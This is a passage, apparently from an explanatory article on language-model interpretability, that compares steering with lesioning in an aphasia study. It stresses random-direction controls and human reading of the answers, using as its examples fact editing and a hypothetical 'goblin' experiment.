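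Later work suggests that researchers can make more lasting edits if they locate the components that look a fact up, rather than any components where an intervention changes the answer. In 2024 Phillip Guo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which components to retrain in order to edit or remove facts. When they retrained the lookup components, the changes held up better under rephrased questions and were harder to reverse with further training than when they retrained components chosen for their effect on the output.

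In the aphasia study, steering models along the Broca and Wernicke directions produced the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, according to the classifier, while lesioning the same models did so in 1 of 139. The researchers chose where to steer by trying different layers, without first locating damage that caused the same errors. If the aim is to change behaviour, testing interventions directly may work better than starting from a lesion map.

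But steering needs strict controls. To test whether steering could reverse a lesion, the researchers removed the lesion's own aphasia direction from the damaged model's activity. This stopped the targeted errors in 53 of 54 cases, but in 52 of those 53 the answer was scrambled. Counting only the targeted errors would have made this look like a near-perfect cure. Removing a random direction also stopped the errors in 50 or 51 cases.

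A similar experiment on goblins could fail in the same way. If removing a "creature" direction eliminates the word "goblin", the investigator should also remove several random directions of comparable strength in the same conversations and have people read the answers. The creature direction is a credible cause only if removing it eliminates the word much more often than removing the random directions does, and if the model can still explain the flaw in Roth's code.
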